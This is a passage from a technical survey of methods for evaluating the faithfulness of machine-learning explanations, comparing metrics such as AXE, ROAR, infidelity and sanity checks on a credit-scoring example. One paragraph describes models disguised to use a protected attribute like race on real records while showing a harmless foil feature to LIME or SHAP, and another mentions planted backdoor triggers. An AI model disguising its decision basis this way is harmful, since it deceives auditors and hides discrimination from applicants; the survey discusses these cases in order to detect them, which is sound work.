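The conflicts are obvious in the loan example because its joint effect is large, but researchers have also found them in real models. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychometrics to criteria for judging heat maps. Shanklin and colleagues report that these tests showed the criteria did not measure the same notion of fidelity. In 2023, Barr and colleagues called the conflict a second disagreement problem, among faithfulness metrics rather than explanations.

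*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) introduced LATEC, the largest comparison. This benchmark scores 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics on several kinds of network and input, including images, 3D volumes and point clouds. It covers 7,560 combinations and includes 326,000 heat maps and 378,000 scores. The paper reports a high risk that conflicting metrics make rankings of methods unreliable, and it proposes ranking the methods on each property using all the metrics for that property together.

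The top method in LATEC was Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many references. No comparable study had tested it, so earlier rankings also depended on which methods those studies included. Pooling the metrics makes a ranking less dependent on any one of them, but it still depends on which metrics are pooled, just as an average of explanations depends on which methods it includes. LATEC's rankings also come from image-like data and may not apply to a bank's records.

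The number of criteria is itself an obstacle. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the automatic tests that researchers have proposed for explanations. They screened 866 papers in full, kept 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one, and sorted more than 400 metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen groups mainly measure fidelity, the paper's term for faithfulness, and three more partly do. They concluded that no approach to measuring fidelity is universally accepted. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so a lender that calculates a score may not know whether it is good enough.

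The criterion people use may depend on which metrics their software includes. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) counted nine faithfulness metrics in the Quantus library, two in AIX360 and one in Captum. Many metrics were designed for images. To apply one of them to tables, the team had to format each record as an image and treat its features as pixels.

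### Inputs the model has never seen

Most of these criteria depend on altered inputs, which may look nothing like the model's training data. Deleting words leaves broken sentences, and replacing part of a photograph with random pixels creates a pattern that no camera would record. If the score then falls, the tester can't tell whether it fell because the removed information mattered or because the altered input was strange.

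Rawal, Fu and colleagues tested whether PGI could identify the correct explanation in a simple example. The data have two features and form four clusters, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 if the first feature is positive and 0 otherwise, so a correct explanation of the case at (2, 2) must rank the first feature higher. Adding a little noise leaves the first feature positive, so the prediction doesn't change and both features get a PGI of 0. With enough noise to change the prediction, many of the altered cases fall outside the clusters, where the model had no training data. Choosing a suitable amount of noise would require knowing in advance where the model's output changes.

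Retraining the model partly solves this problem. In ROAR, a procedure Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, the tester removes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new model on the altered records, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on altered records, the ones used to test it resemble its training data.

But the result describes the retrained model. Suppose that short credit history and high utilization always occur together, as in an earlier version of the loan example. A model trained without credit history can use utilization instead and lose no accuracy. Credit history would then appear unimportant under ROAR, although replacing that entry lowers the original model's score by 4 points. Retraining is therefore more useful for finding which features carry unique information in the data than for answering a question about one refusal.

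Dembinsky and colleagues make the same distinction in their classification of metrics. Tests that change the model can be used to compare explanation methods in general, but only tests on the existing model can give a user information about an explanation in the setting where it will be used.

### Criteria that share the methods' assumptions

A criterion that alters inputs may also favour explanation methods that alter them in the same way. Rawal and colleagues show this by writing a broad class of criteria as

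loss = average over cases x and altered copies z of F( m(z), m(x) + I · (z − x) )

where m is the model, I contains the feature importances, and F measures the error of the explanation's prediction for the altered copy. They then define a new explanation method that simply returns the I with the lowest loss. By definition, no method can beat it on that criterion. With squared error, different choices of altered copies turn this winning method into LIME, SHAP or the plain gradient. The experiment by Han and colleagues on life expectancy found the same pattern, with each group of methods scoring best on its own kind of alteration.

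The explanation with the lowest infidelity may not be sensible. Suppose the lender measures infidelity by replacing each factor with probability 1/2, as in the middle row of the infidelity table. The attributions with the lowest possible infidelity are then 2.4 for H, 2.4 for U, 3.4 for D and 2.9 for Q. Their infidelity is 1.2, compared with 2 for Shapley values and 4 for occlusion. But removing a delinquency always lowers the score by exactly 3, not the 3.4 attributed to D. The extra 0.4 only offsets part of the error that the joint effect of H and U causes.

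Removal tests also have a flaw that Haufe and colleagues criticize in the explanation methods. An explanation scores better on these tests if it includes a suppressor variable, which affects the model's output but has no connection to the outcome. If a doctor wants to know which symptoms indicate a disease, such a test would not show that an explanation had included an unrelated one.

The circularity matters less if a lender wants to know how far the score would fall after any single correction. Single replacements are then the right test, and occlusion's perfect result is valid. The circularity becomes a problem when the same result is used in a benchmark as evidence that occlusion is the more faithful method in general.

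### Scoring explanations with real records

Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for a better criterion. Local contextualization means the criterion shouldn't always favour the same explanation for different cases, and model relativism means it shouldn't do so for different models. On-manifold evaluation means a score shouldn't depend on how the model behaves for inputs unlike the real data. PGI and PGU satisfy the first two principles but not the third.

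Their own criterion, AXE, uses only existing records. To score an explanation of one case, the tester takes only the n features it ranks highest. The tester then finds the k records most similar to the case on those features and checks how well the model's outputs for them predict its output for the case. If those features are the ones that matter, the model should give similar records the same decision.

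For the diabetes prediction, Rawal and colleagues used four features and five neighbours. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4. In the example with four clusters, AXE ranked the correct explanation higher for every number of neighbours they tried.

Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on models designed to produce misleading explanations. Slack and colleagues had earlier shown how to disguise a model that bases its decisions on a protected attribute such as race. The disguised model uses that attribute on real records but switches to a harmless "foil" feature on the artificial records that LIME or SHAP creates, so the explanation shows the foil instead. Rawal and colleagues compared accurate and misleading explanations in ten such set-ups, using data on credit and crime. AXE gave the accurate explanations a higher average score in all ten. PGI failed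 to do so in three and PGU in seven, presumably because they also rely on artificial records. In a separate comparison of explanation methods, PGI and PGU ranked a method that produces random numbers particularly well.

The perfect result came from a favourable test. The protected feature alone determined the disguised models' decisions, so it scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on AXE, while the foils scored at most 0.77. An unused feature that closely tracks the protected one would be harder to tell apart from it. If short credit history and high utilization always occurred together, AXE would give both the same score even if the model used only one of them.

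For the same reason, AXE cannot distinguish two models that make identical predictions on the available records. A follow-up paper by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argues that evaluation should reveal differences in how the models in a Rashomon set work. These are models that predict about equally well but may work differently. AXE, however, can reveal those differences only where the models' predictions differ.

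AXE also depends on the population and the lender's cutoff. Suppose all 16 kinds of loan applicant are equally common, and the neighbours match the refused applicant on both named factors. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above 6, it refuses three of the four kinds of applicant with both H and U, but only one of the four with both D and Q, so AXE is 0.75 for H and U and 0.25 for D and Q. If the cutoff is 5, AXE is still 0.75 for H and U but rises to 1 for D and Q. The best two reasons change, although the model's formula and the applicant's score stay the same.

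AXE is close to the sufficiency criterion with conditional removal, which fills in missing features from matching records, so the dispute about that rule also applies to AXE. A lender worried about manipulated models has good reason to ignore how a model behaves on impossible applications, but an engineer preparing for a new group of customers might need to know about that behaviour.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

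Someone who understands how a model uses its features should be able to predict its output. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn this idea into a test without human subjects. For each feature, they group past cases by the feature's value and average the importance that the explanation method gave the feature in each group. These averages form a curve that relates the feature's value to its effect. To predict the model's output for a new case, they read each feature's curve at the case's value for that feature and add the readings. They fit nothing except the overall level, so a clever fitting procedure can't compensate for a poor explanation.

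The score is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the rebuilt version reproduces. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse than that.

They compared SHAP and LIME with two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction when one feature takes each of its values in turn. Accumulated local effects add up the changes in the prediction between neighbouring values, which avoids unlikely combinations of features. On 13 real datasets with four types of model, the average R² was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for accumulated local effects, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. LIME scored low partly because its numbers were too small. When they rescaled the curves to fit the model, LIME reached 0.76 and SHAP 0.82.

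Selbæk and Hammer checked that the test responds to the explanation by shuffling the values along each curve, which made R² negative for all four methods. They also warn against predicting a new case by averaging the SHAP totals of nearby cases. SHAP values always add up to the model's output minus a constant, so this shortcut only averages the model's own outputs, and invented SHAP values with the same totals would get the same score.

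Another check weakens the result somewhat, because much of the explanations' score could be achieved without them. The team built curves from the model's predictions alone, and after rescaling, these had an average R² of 0.78. SHAP and the two curve methods scored higher, at 0.81 to 0.82, but LIME scored lower, at 0.76.

SHAP's lead also depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer proved that adding up partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of a model if the features are independent. On artificial data with independent features, SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence. SHAP led on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features depend on each other.

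With strongly correlated features, partial dependence described some models much better than others. At a correlation of 0.85, its R² was about 0.9 for two kinds of tree-based model but only 0.54 for a neural network and 0.62 for a support vector machine. The likely reason is again that partial dependence uses unrealistic inputs. A tree-based model can't predict values beyond those it learned, while the other two can give extreme outputs for feature combinations absent from their training data. The team did not test this explanation directly.

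The test adds the curves together, so an explanation can't score higher by describing a joint effect. In the loan example, if the factors are independent and each is present in half of applicants, the best additive summary is the earlier formula that is off by 1 point for every applicant. Its R² is about 0.85. No additive explanation could score higher, so a score of 0.85 would reflect a limit of additive explanations rather than a fault in the method that produced them. This calculation doesn't give a reliable upper limit when features are dependent.

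The test also measures a method's average behaviour over many cases, so a lender could use it to choose between SHAP and LIME for its credit model, but not to check the explanation of a particular refusal.

### Testing the criteria themselves

Selbæk and Hammer compared their test with five older metrics, using each to rank the four explanation methods for the same model and data. The new test's rankings agreed moderately with those from faithfulness correlation (a rank correlation of 0.45) and infidelity (0.43). They had almost no relation to the rankings from max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly, or from complexity and sparseness, which measure how evenly importance is spread across features.

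Agreement doesn't show which metric is right, so Selbæk and Hammer also built pairs of explanations in which one was known to be better. They damaged an explanation by adding noise to its curves or shuffling the values along them, then checked whether each metric ranked the intact version higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Metric | Success with moderate noise | Success with shuffled curves | Average over all four kinds of damage |
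|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99.8% | 98% |
| Rebuilding the model | 93% | 99.5% | 97% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 35% | 74% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 29% | 35% |
| Complexity | 34% | 28% | 32% |

The complexity and sparseness metrics usually gave the damaged explanation a better score. Noise tends to inflate a few features at random, which makes an explanation look simpler and more focused. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, but when benchmarks list them beside faithfulness scores, readers may treat a better number as a better explanation. Infidelity handled heavy noise well but usually gave the shuffled curves a better score than the intact ones. Selbæk and Hammer say this is because shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects and only assigns them to the wrong feature values.

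The experiment damaged curves, which may favour the metric that uses curves. The success of max-sensitivity also shows that a metric can pass without measuring accuracy. An explanation that gave every applicant the same four numbers would be perfectly stable, however wrong the numbers were. The experiment is better for identifying bad metrics than for confirming good ones, and it can't show which of two undamaged explanations is more accurate, such as those that occlusion and Shapley values give for the loan.

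### What "faithfulness" leaves open

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega explain the conflicts by breaking each criterion into three parts. The comparison determines which altered inputs the tester uses. The assessment determines which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation combines the results into one score. In symbols,

faithfulness = A over comparisons ω drawn from ν of [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

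where ν is the distribution of comparisons, ℓ is the assessment, A is the aggregation and s is the model's score.

| Criterion | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named features | Fall in the score | None needed |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the named features | How much of the score remains | None needed |
| Infidelity | Make a range of chosen changes | Squared error of the predicted fall | Mean |
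| Faithfulness correlation | Remove random sets of one size | Predicted fall paired with actual fall | Correlation |
| Deletion curve | Remove the top features step by step | Fall in the score | Mean |
| Insertion curve | Restore the top features step by step | Height of the score | Mean |

Requiring a faithful explanation to accurately represent the model's behaviour doesn't settle any of the three parts, though everyone may agree on the requirement. An explanation that lists "delinquency and recent inquiries" might mean that the score depends on these factors, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to produce a high score, which sufficiency tests. A list of numbers is just as ambiguous, since it might predict the effect of each change or only rank the features.

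The criteria conflict in the loan example even though every number in it is exact, so noise can't explain the conflict. Shanklin and colleagues contrast their account with the view that the criteria are noisy measures of one quantity. If they were, researchers should look for the most reliable one, and the psychometric tests by Tomsett and colleagues would suit that search because reliable measures of the same thing should agree. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that, given three explanations of one output, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation first. The model in their proof never lowers its score when a feature is added, so the disagreement doesn't depend on erratic model behaviour.

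Measurement error still matters once the claim is fixed. Two testers might agree to average over all possible replacements but get different results because they sampled too few. More samples would resolve that disagreement, but not one between a test that replaces one factor and a test that replaces four. The damaged curves of Selbæk and Hammer show another kind of failure, in which a metric doesn't track faithfulness under any reasonable interpretation.

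A third possibility is that researchers disagree about what faithfulness means. One might require an explanation to match the model's internal computation, while another might care only about how the model's outputs change. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight criteria share a single standard, because all of them judge an explanation by the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. The criteria have this in common partly because they were chosen to fit a formula that admits only tests of that kind and leaves out retraining. The result therefore can't show that the wider field agrees on a standard. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to feature attributions and lists of important features.

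Within that scope, the three parts give a lender a specific claim to defend. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant, "Correcting this entry would lower your score the most." To test that claim, we replace one entry at a time with its correct value and compare how far the score falls. By this test, H and U are the best answers. If the lender instead says, "These two factors alone account for most of your score," we test the claim by keeping only those factors, and the best answer is the pair D and Q. The formula doesn't determine which statement a refused applicant should receive. That depends on the explanation's purpose and, for credit notices, on the law.

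## Testing accuracy on cases with a known answer

Researchers can also test explanations on artificial cases for which they know the correct answer. Some write the model by hand, some generate data in which only chosen features carry information, and some use pictures with removable parts. These approaches establish different things, so the meaning of a benchmark score depends on how its designers determined the correct answers.

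### Models written by hand

A researcher who writes the model's formula knows which features it uses. Suppose we add the applicant's shoe size to the loan example as a fifth factor but leave it out of the formula. Any explanation that gives shoe size some importance is then wrong about the model. The formula always adds 3 points for a delinquency, so an explanation that compares an applicant who has one with an applicant who doesn't must give the delinquency a contribution of 3.

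The formula alone doesn't determine how much of the joint effect of short credit history and high utilization should be attributed to each feature. The tester has to choose a rule for dividing it, and that choice determines whether occlusion or Shapley values get a perfect accuracy score.

In 2021 Guidotti built classifiers out of explicit rules and tested whether explanation methods could recover those rules. Stefanowski reports that methods that explain with rules failed to find all the features in the true rules as the number of features grew. Methods that score feature importance missed some relevant features and gave others the wrong weight. Stefanowski takes this as a warning against relying on fidelity alone, since an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions well and still miss features that the model uses.

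Tests that use a set of rules as the model can't cover explanation methods that use a network's gradients, because rules have no gradient. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs artificial data with handcrafted models, each designed to show how a method handles a particular behaviour, such as one type of interaction between features. Software engineers similarly use "unit tests" to check one function at a time. The known answers are reliable, but the models are much simpler than the ones people need explained.

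### Signals planted in the data

Most benchmarks train a model in the usual way and control the data instead. Wilming and colleagues generated artificial images of two classes with the formula

x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η

Here x is the list of pixel values and y is the class, either 1 or −1. The pattern a marks the pixels that carry the class signal. The pattern d marks the pixels affected by a distractor ρ, a random number unrelated to the class. The term η is noise. The three λs add up to 1 and set the strengths of the signal, the distractor and the noise. If the signal gets 0.2, the other two get 0.4 each.

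Where the two patterns overlap, the distractor obscures the signal, and pixels that contain only the distractor act as suppressor variables. The team trained linear classifiers on these images and tested methods including LIME, SHAP, anchors, permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through a network. Most of the methods could not distinguish the informative pixels from the suppressors.

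This benchmark's correct answer is the pattern a, which is a property of the data. A SHAP explanation that highlights a distractor pixel may therefore describe the classifier exactly and still receive a lower score.

Researchers have planted signals in many other kinds of data. Haufe and colleagues cite a benchmark that adds artificial lesions to real brain scans. For time series, *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides free software that adds a distinctive pattern to a background signal and records its location. One of its scores is the share of importance that an explanation assigns to the window containing the pattern. If the window covers a tenth of the series, an explanation that spreads importance evenly would score 0.1.

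An online guide from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists other tests. In one, researchers train a model to change its answer whenever a small mark, called a backdoor trigger, appears in the input, so the mark is the known reason for the change. In another, they tile several pictures into a mosaic and check whether the explanation highlights the right tile.

### When the model ignores the planted signal

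The main objection to planted signals is that a trained model may not use them. Suppose only high credit utilization causes default in an artificial dataset, but nearly every applicant with high utilization also has recent credit inquiries. A network could learn to rely on the inquiries and still predict well. An explanation that named the inquiries would describe the network correctly, but the benchmark would count it as an error. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark library with eight artificial and real datasets, credits Faber and colleagues with demonstrating this flaw in earlier artificial data.

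These tests assume that a model that predicts accurately relies on the intended features. The assumption is safest when no other features in the data would allow accurate predictions. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds don't predict the shape, so the paper counts any importance an explanation gives them as an error. In ordinary photographs, however, a network may recognise a bird partly by the sky behind it.

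This design only partly justifies its answer key, which marks the whole shape as important. A network could recognise a square from its corners alone, and an accurate explanation would then highlight only the corners.

*OpenXAI* generates records with independent features, clearly separated groups of cases and a clear influence for each feature. It proves that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the planted explanation. *XAI-Units* describes the condition more strictly, saying that the model must be the most accurate possible. It argues that planted answers are trustworthy only with handcrafted models, because models that use different features can fit the same data equally well. *OpenXAI*'s position seems reasonable when the features are independent and the model is nearly perfect. The features in a bank's records are seldom independent, so a lender can't assume that the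 guarantee holds for a signal planted in those records.

Testers can also score only the cases the model predicts correctly and confidently, as the DFKI guide recommends. This removes cases where the model clearly failed to learn the signal. But the model can still be right for the wrong reason in the remaining cases. Those cases also don't show how well a method explains the model's mistakes, which engineers often need to understand.

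### Computing the answer from the trained model

FunnyBirds, a benchmark that Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, avoids the objection by measuring what the trained model does. It consists of computer-generated birds in 50 classes, each with its own combination of parts such as beak, wings and tail. The tester removes one part, fills the gap with the background behind it, and records how far the model's output falls. That fall is the part's true importance. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures are similar to those the model was trained on.

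Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended this design to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable classes, and converted each outline into a time series by measuring the distance from the bird's centre to successive points along its edge. For tabular data, they generated records with three features and trained a network to reproduce a known formula.

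The table below gives their similarity scores for nine methods. To calculate similarity, a tester scales the explanation and the correct answer so that each adds up to 1, takes the smaller of the two numbers for each feature, and adds these up. A perfect explanation scores 1.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
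| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE (averages over random masks) | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.42 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.39 | – |
| LORE (derives rules from similar cases) | – | – | 0.78 |

The metrics conflicted even when the answer was known. On the silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity but was the best at separating important pixels from randomly chosen ones. It scored 0.93 on that measure, while the plain gradient scored 0.50, which is the level of guessing. LIME and KernelSHAP first divide a picture into regions, which separates the bird from the background. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, both methods then failed to assign the right importance to the bird's parts.

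The settings may explain some of the low scores. KernelSHAP used only 25 altered copies of each silhouette, compared with 1,500 for LIME. On the time series, KernelSHAP treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature, and the team gave it a small set of reference cases to keep the computation manageable. Its score of 0.01 is weak evidence of how it would perform with a few long segments.

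The plain gradient scored nearly perfectly on the tables because the correct importance was defined almost exactly as a gradient is. Each feature had 100 steps between 0 and 1, and its correct importance was the change in output when it moved down by one step. The other methods on the tables, apart from LORE, compared the case with a reference of 0, so they measured something else.

Suppose the formula is simplified to a linear score, 0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.125x₃, and the case is (0.2, 0.8, 0.8). The answer key, found by moving each feature down one step, gives importance shares of 57%, 29% and 14%. Integrated Gradients measures contributions relative to 0, which are 25%, 50% and 25%. These figures are correct, yet their similarity to the answer key is 0.68. The 0.64 in the table is therefore no evidence that Integrated Gradients described the network badly.

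FunnyBirds has the same limitation, because it computes its answer key by removing one part at a time, which is occlusion. For the loan, the key would be 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, and exact Shapley values would have a similarity of 0.83 to that key. The key would also miss two parts that were each enough to identify the bird. Computing the answer from the trained model establishes whether the model uses the signal, but the designer still decides what "importance" means.

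### Tests that can only disqualify

Even when researchers don't know the correct explanation of a model, they know that the explanation should change if the model changes. Adebayo and colleagues based two "sanity checks" on this idea in 2018. In the parameter test, they randomized a network's layers one after another, starting with those nearest the output, and compared the heat maps at each stage with the original. They also randomized single layers separately. Guided Backpropagation's heat maps hardly changed in this test.

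The data test uses a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them. This network can only guess the labels of new images. If its heat maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be showing what the correctly trained network learned about the classes.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which builds a coarse heat map from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input were harder to judge. A bird was still visible in both methods' maps after the team had randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the pixels' importance changed so much that the rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost immediately. A person looking only at the maps could easily miss this change, because both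 methods multiply a gradient by the input, which keeps the picture visible even when the gradient is random.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the result of a sanity check depends on the task. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains only the digit, so the saliency map for a random network may highlight it, just as the map for a trained network should. The two maps would then match even if the explanation method worked perfectly.

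They therefore designed tasks with a known answer that a random network would be unlikely to highlight. In one, each image paired an object from a first group with one from a second, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label was always the object from the first group. The trained network was right about 77% of the time. In the example maps they show, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for untrained ones. Both methods passed these tasks, so the results gave no reason to prefer either.

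Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the scoring. The original study measured the similarity of two maps partly with SSIM, a standard index for comparing images. One factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes this factor tiny. Since the test rewards low similarity, a method that returned fresh noise every time would get an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks are often noisy, so the test favours them.

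Randomizing from the output end also leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers filter out a patch of grass, it can't affect any later layer, so an accurate map must show the grass as unimportant both before and after randomization. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that if one group of signals is ten times as strong as another of the same size, and its total contribution to a randomized neuron is positive, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomizing that layer may barely change the output, in which case an accurate explanation should barely change either.

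Binder and colleagues also compared the randomization sanity check with a test that blurs the most highlighted patches of a photograph. Guided Backpropagation did much better than the gradient methods on this test, the reverse of its result under randomization. Binder and colleagues accept that the blurring test has the usual weaknesses of tests on altered inputs. They advise using randomization as a yes-or-no check and not to rank the methods that pass.

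Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version removes some of the noise in each explanation by averaging it over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. The gradient methods then did worse, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise had therefore biased the comparison, but most of the gap remained after smoothing.

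The other version randomizes the whole network and doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It calculates

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

where e is the original explanation, ê is the explanation after randomization, and ξ measures how complex an explanation is. The score should be positive, because a random network has no clear reasons to show. A method that always returned noise would score about zero, since its maps are equally complex before and after.

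These critics dispute what a particular result means, not the principle that an explanation should depend on the model. Passing the test is weak evidence for a method, as the noise example shows. Failing it counts against the method only if the randomization changed how the model responds to the input and the correct explanation should have changed as a result. A tester can meet these conditions by randomizing every layer, keeping the signs of the importance scores, and choosing images in which the trained network has to ignore something prominent.

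Guided Backpropagation's failure on ordinary photographs still matters to an engineer debugging a photo classifier, because even if the object is the right thing to highlight, a network that had learned nothing would produce nearly the same map.

The randomization check is of little use to a lender choosing between LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. These methods calculate importance from the model's outputs, so their results will almost always change when randomization changes the outputs.

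### Whether artificial results carry over

No one can check directly whether a method that succeeds on artificial cases will succeed on real ones, because the real ones have no known answer. Comparing results across artificial datasets gives some indirect evidence. In the study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, KernelSHAP and LIME had lower similarity than the three gradient-based methods on silhouettes and tables. But LIME did far better than KernelSHAP on the time series, and both did better than the gradient-based methods on the silhouettes by a different metric. Guided Backpropagation's results also changed with the task. If rankings change this much between artificial datasets, a lender shouldn't expect any one of them to hold for its own records.

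Failures are more informative than successes, because one clear failure disproves the claim that a method always finds the features a model uses, while a success supports the claim only for similar cases. Haufe and colleagues argue that benchmarks can only partly validate a method but are very useful for exposing faults. They cite a controlled study of heat maps in which many methods favoured certain eye-catching image features, whether those features were informative, irrelevant or absent from the training data. A hospital has good reason to suspect the same bias in heat maps of its own scans.

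### A small test on one's own data

A lender can make artificial test cases more like real ones by building them from its own records. It keeps the applicants' real features, which preserves the correlations between them, and replaces the outcomes with ones generated from a formula it has chosen. The formula should include a joint effect like the one in the loan example. The lender also adds a few columns of random numbers that the formula doesn't use, then trains the same type of model it uses in practice.

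*AGOP-IxG* (2026) gives an idea of the scale needed. Its artificial datasets have 5,000 records, 20 features and three classes, with a fifth of the records held back for testing. In the simplest dataset only five features matter, and the correct importance of feature j is

|Wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)| / Σ |Wₗ(xₗ − x̄ₗ)|

where W is a feature's weight for the class in question, x̄ is its average, and the sum covers the five features. A feature with a weight of 2 that is 1.5 above its average contributes 3, which the formula divides by the total for all five. The whole procedure runs four times, each with new data and a new model. The scores cover only correctly classified cases, about 921 of the 1,000 test cases for the simplest dataset and 840 for the one with interactions.

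For the more complicated datasets, *AGOP-IxG* defines the correct answer as the input multiplied by the gradient. This may favour the method it proposes, which belongs to the same family. A lender should instead apply each method's own definition to the planted formula, so that a large error can't come from a difference in definitions. To test SHAP, for instance, the lender would calculate exact Shapley values from the formula, using the same reference and the same rule for removing features as the software.

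Before scoring any explanations, the lender has to check that the model learned the planted formula. The lender should compare the outputs of the model and the formula on both ordinary records and the altered copies that an explanation method creates, because the two can agree on every ordinary record and still differ on the copies. Where they differ, the lender can't use the formula as the answer key.

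A random ranking provides a baseline. With five planted features among 20, the top five of a random ranking would contain 1.25 of them on average, or 25%. The lender can also weaken the signal step by step to see when a method starts to miss it, and increase the number of altered copies to see whether that helps. If a method misses a strong planted signal in these records, even with a well-trained model and plenty of copies, it is a poor candidate for explaining real refusals. Finding the signal is evidence that the method's software and settings work on records like the lender's, but the real credit model may contain joint effects that the planted formula lacks.

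## Testing explanations with the people who will use them

Even if a method finds the reasons planted in a lender's records, the loan officer who uses its output might misread the numbers, ignore them, or trust them too much. A lender therefore has to test an explanation's contextual credibility with people who know the field.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out three levels of evaluation that researchers still use. In application-grounded evaluation, the people who do a job use the explanations in their real task. In human-grounded evaluation, people who often have no expertise in the field do a simplified task. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on computed scores, such as the faithfulness criteria. The less expensive levels are useful, but the evaluation should match the claim, so someone who claims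 that an explanation helps fraud analysts has to test it with fraud analysts.

### Ratings and expert markings

The simplest test is to ask people whether an explanation looks right, or which of two is better. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, object that such questions leave "better" undefined. An engineer debugging a model needs a faithful explanation, while a layperson may accept a less faithful one if it is shorter. Their list of qualities people might want includes both agreement with what the person already knows and new or surprising information. These two qualities conflict, so a high rating is hard to interpret without knowing what the person wanted.

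Medical researchers often test explanations by asking people to rate them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps from Grad-CAM as understandable and trustworthy. In another study the review covers, 118 people without medical expertise rated counterfactual images above LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Neither result shows that the explanations would improve anyone's diagnoses.

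Comparing explanations with experts' markings is more objective. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested how well seven kinds of heat map located ten common abnormalities. All seven did worse than radiologists. For Grad-CAM, one of the seven, the gap was widest when the abnormality was small or had a complex shape. Grad-CAM also tended to be less accurate when the network was less confident, and those are the cases a doctor would most want to check. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, quotes the team's conclusion that such maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

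The result depends partly on how researchers score the overlap. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) uses a hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's most highlighted point falls inside the area an expert outlined. A map can score a hit even if most of its highlighting lies outside that area.

A low score against expert markings also doesn't show whether the map or the network is at fault, because an accurate map of a network that relied on a watermark would miss the tumour too. This makes little difference to a doctor who wants to confirm a diagnosis, since a map that misses the tumour can't confirm it in either case, but an engineer needs to know which one failed.

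### Predicting what the model will do

In another common test, people predict a model's output from its explanation. The assumption is that people who understand a model can predict what it will do. Few jobs consist of predicting a model's output, so this test is a proxy for the real task.

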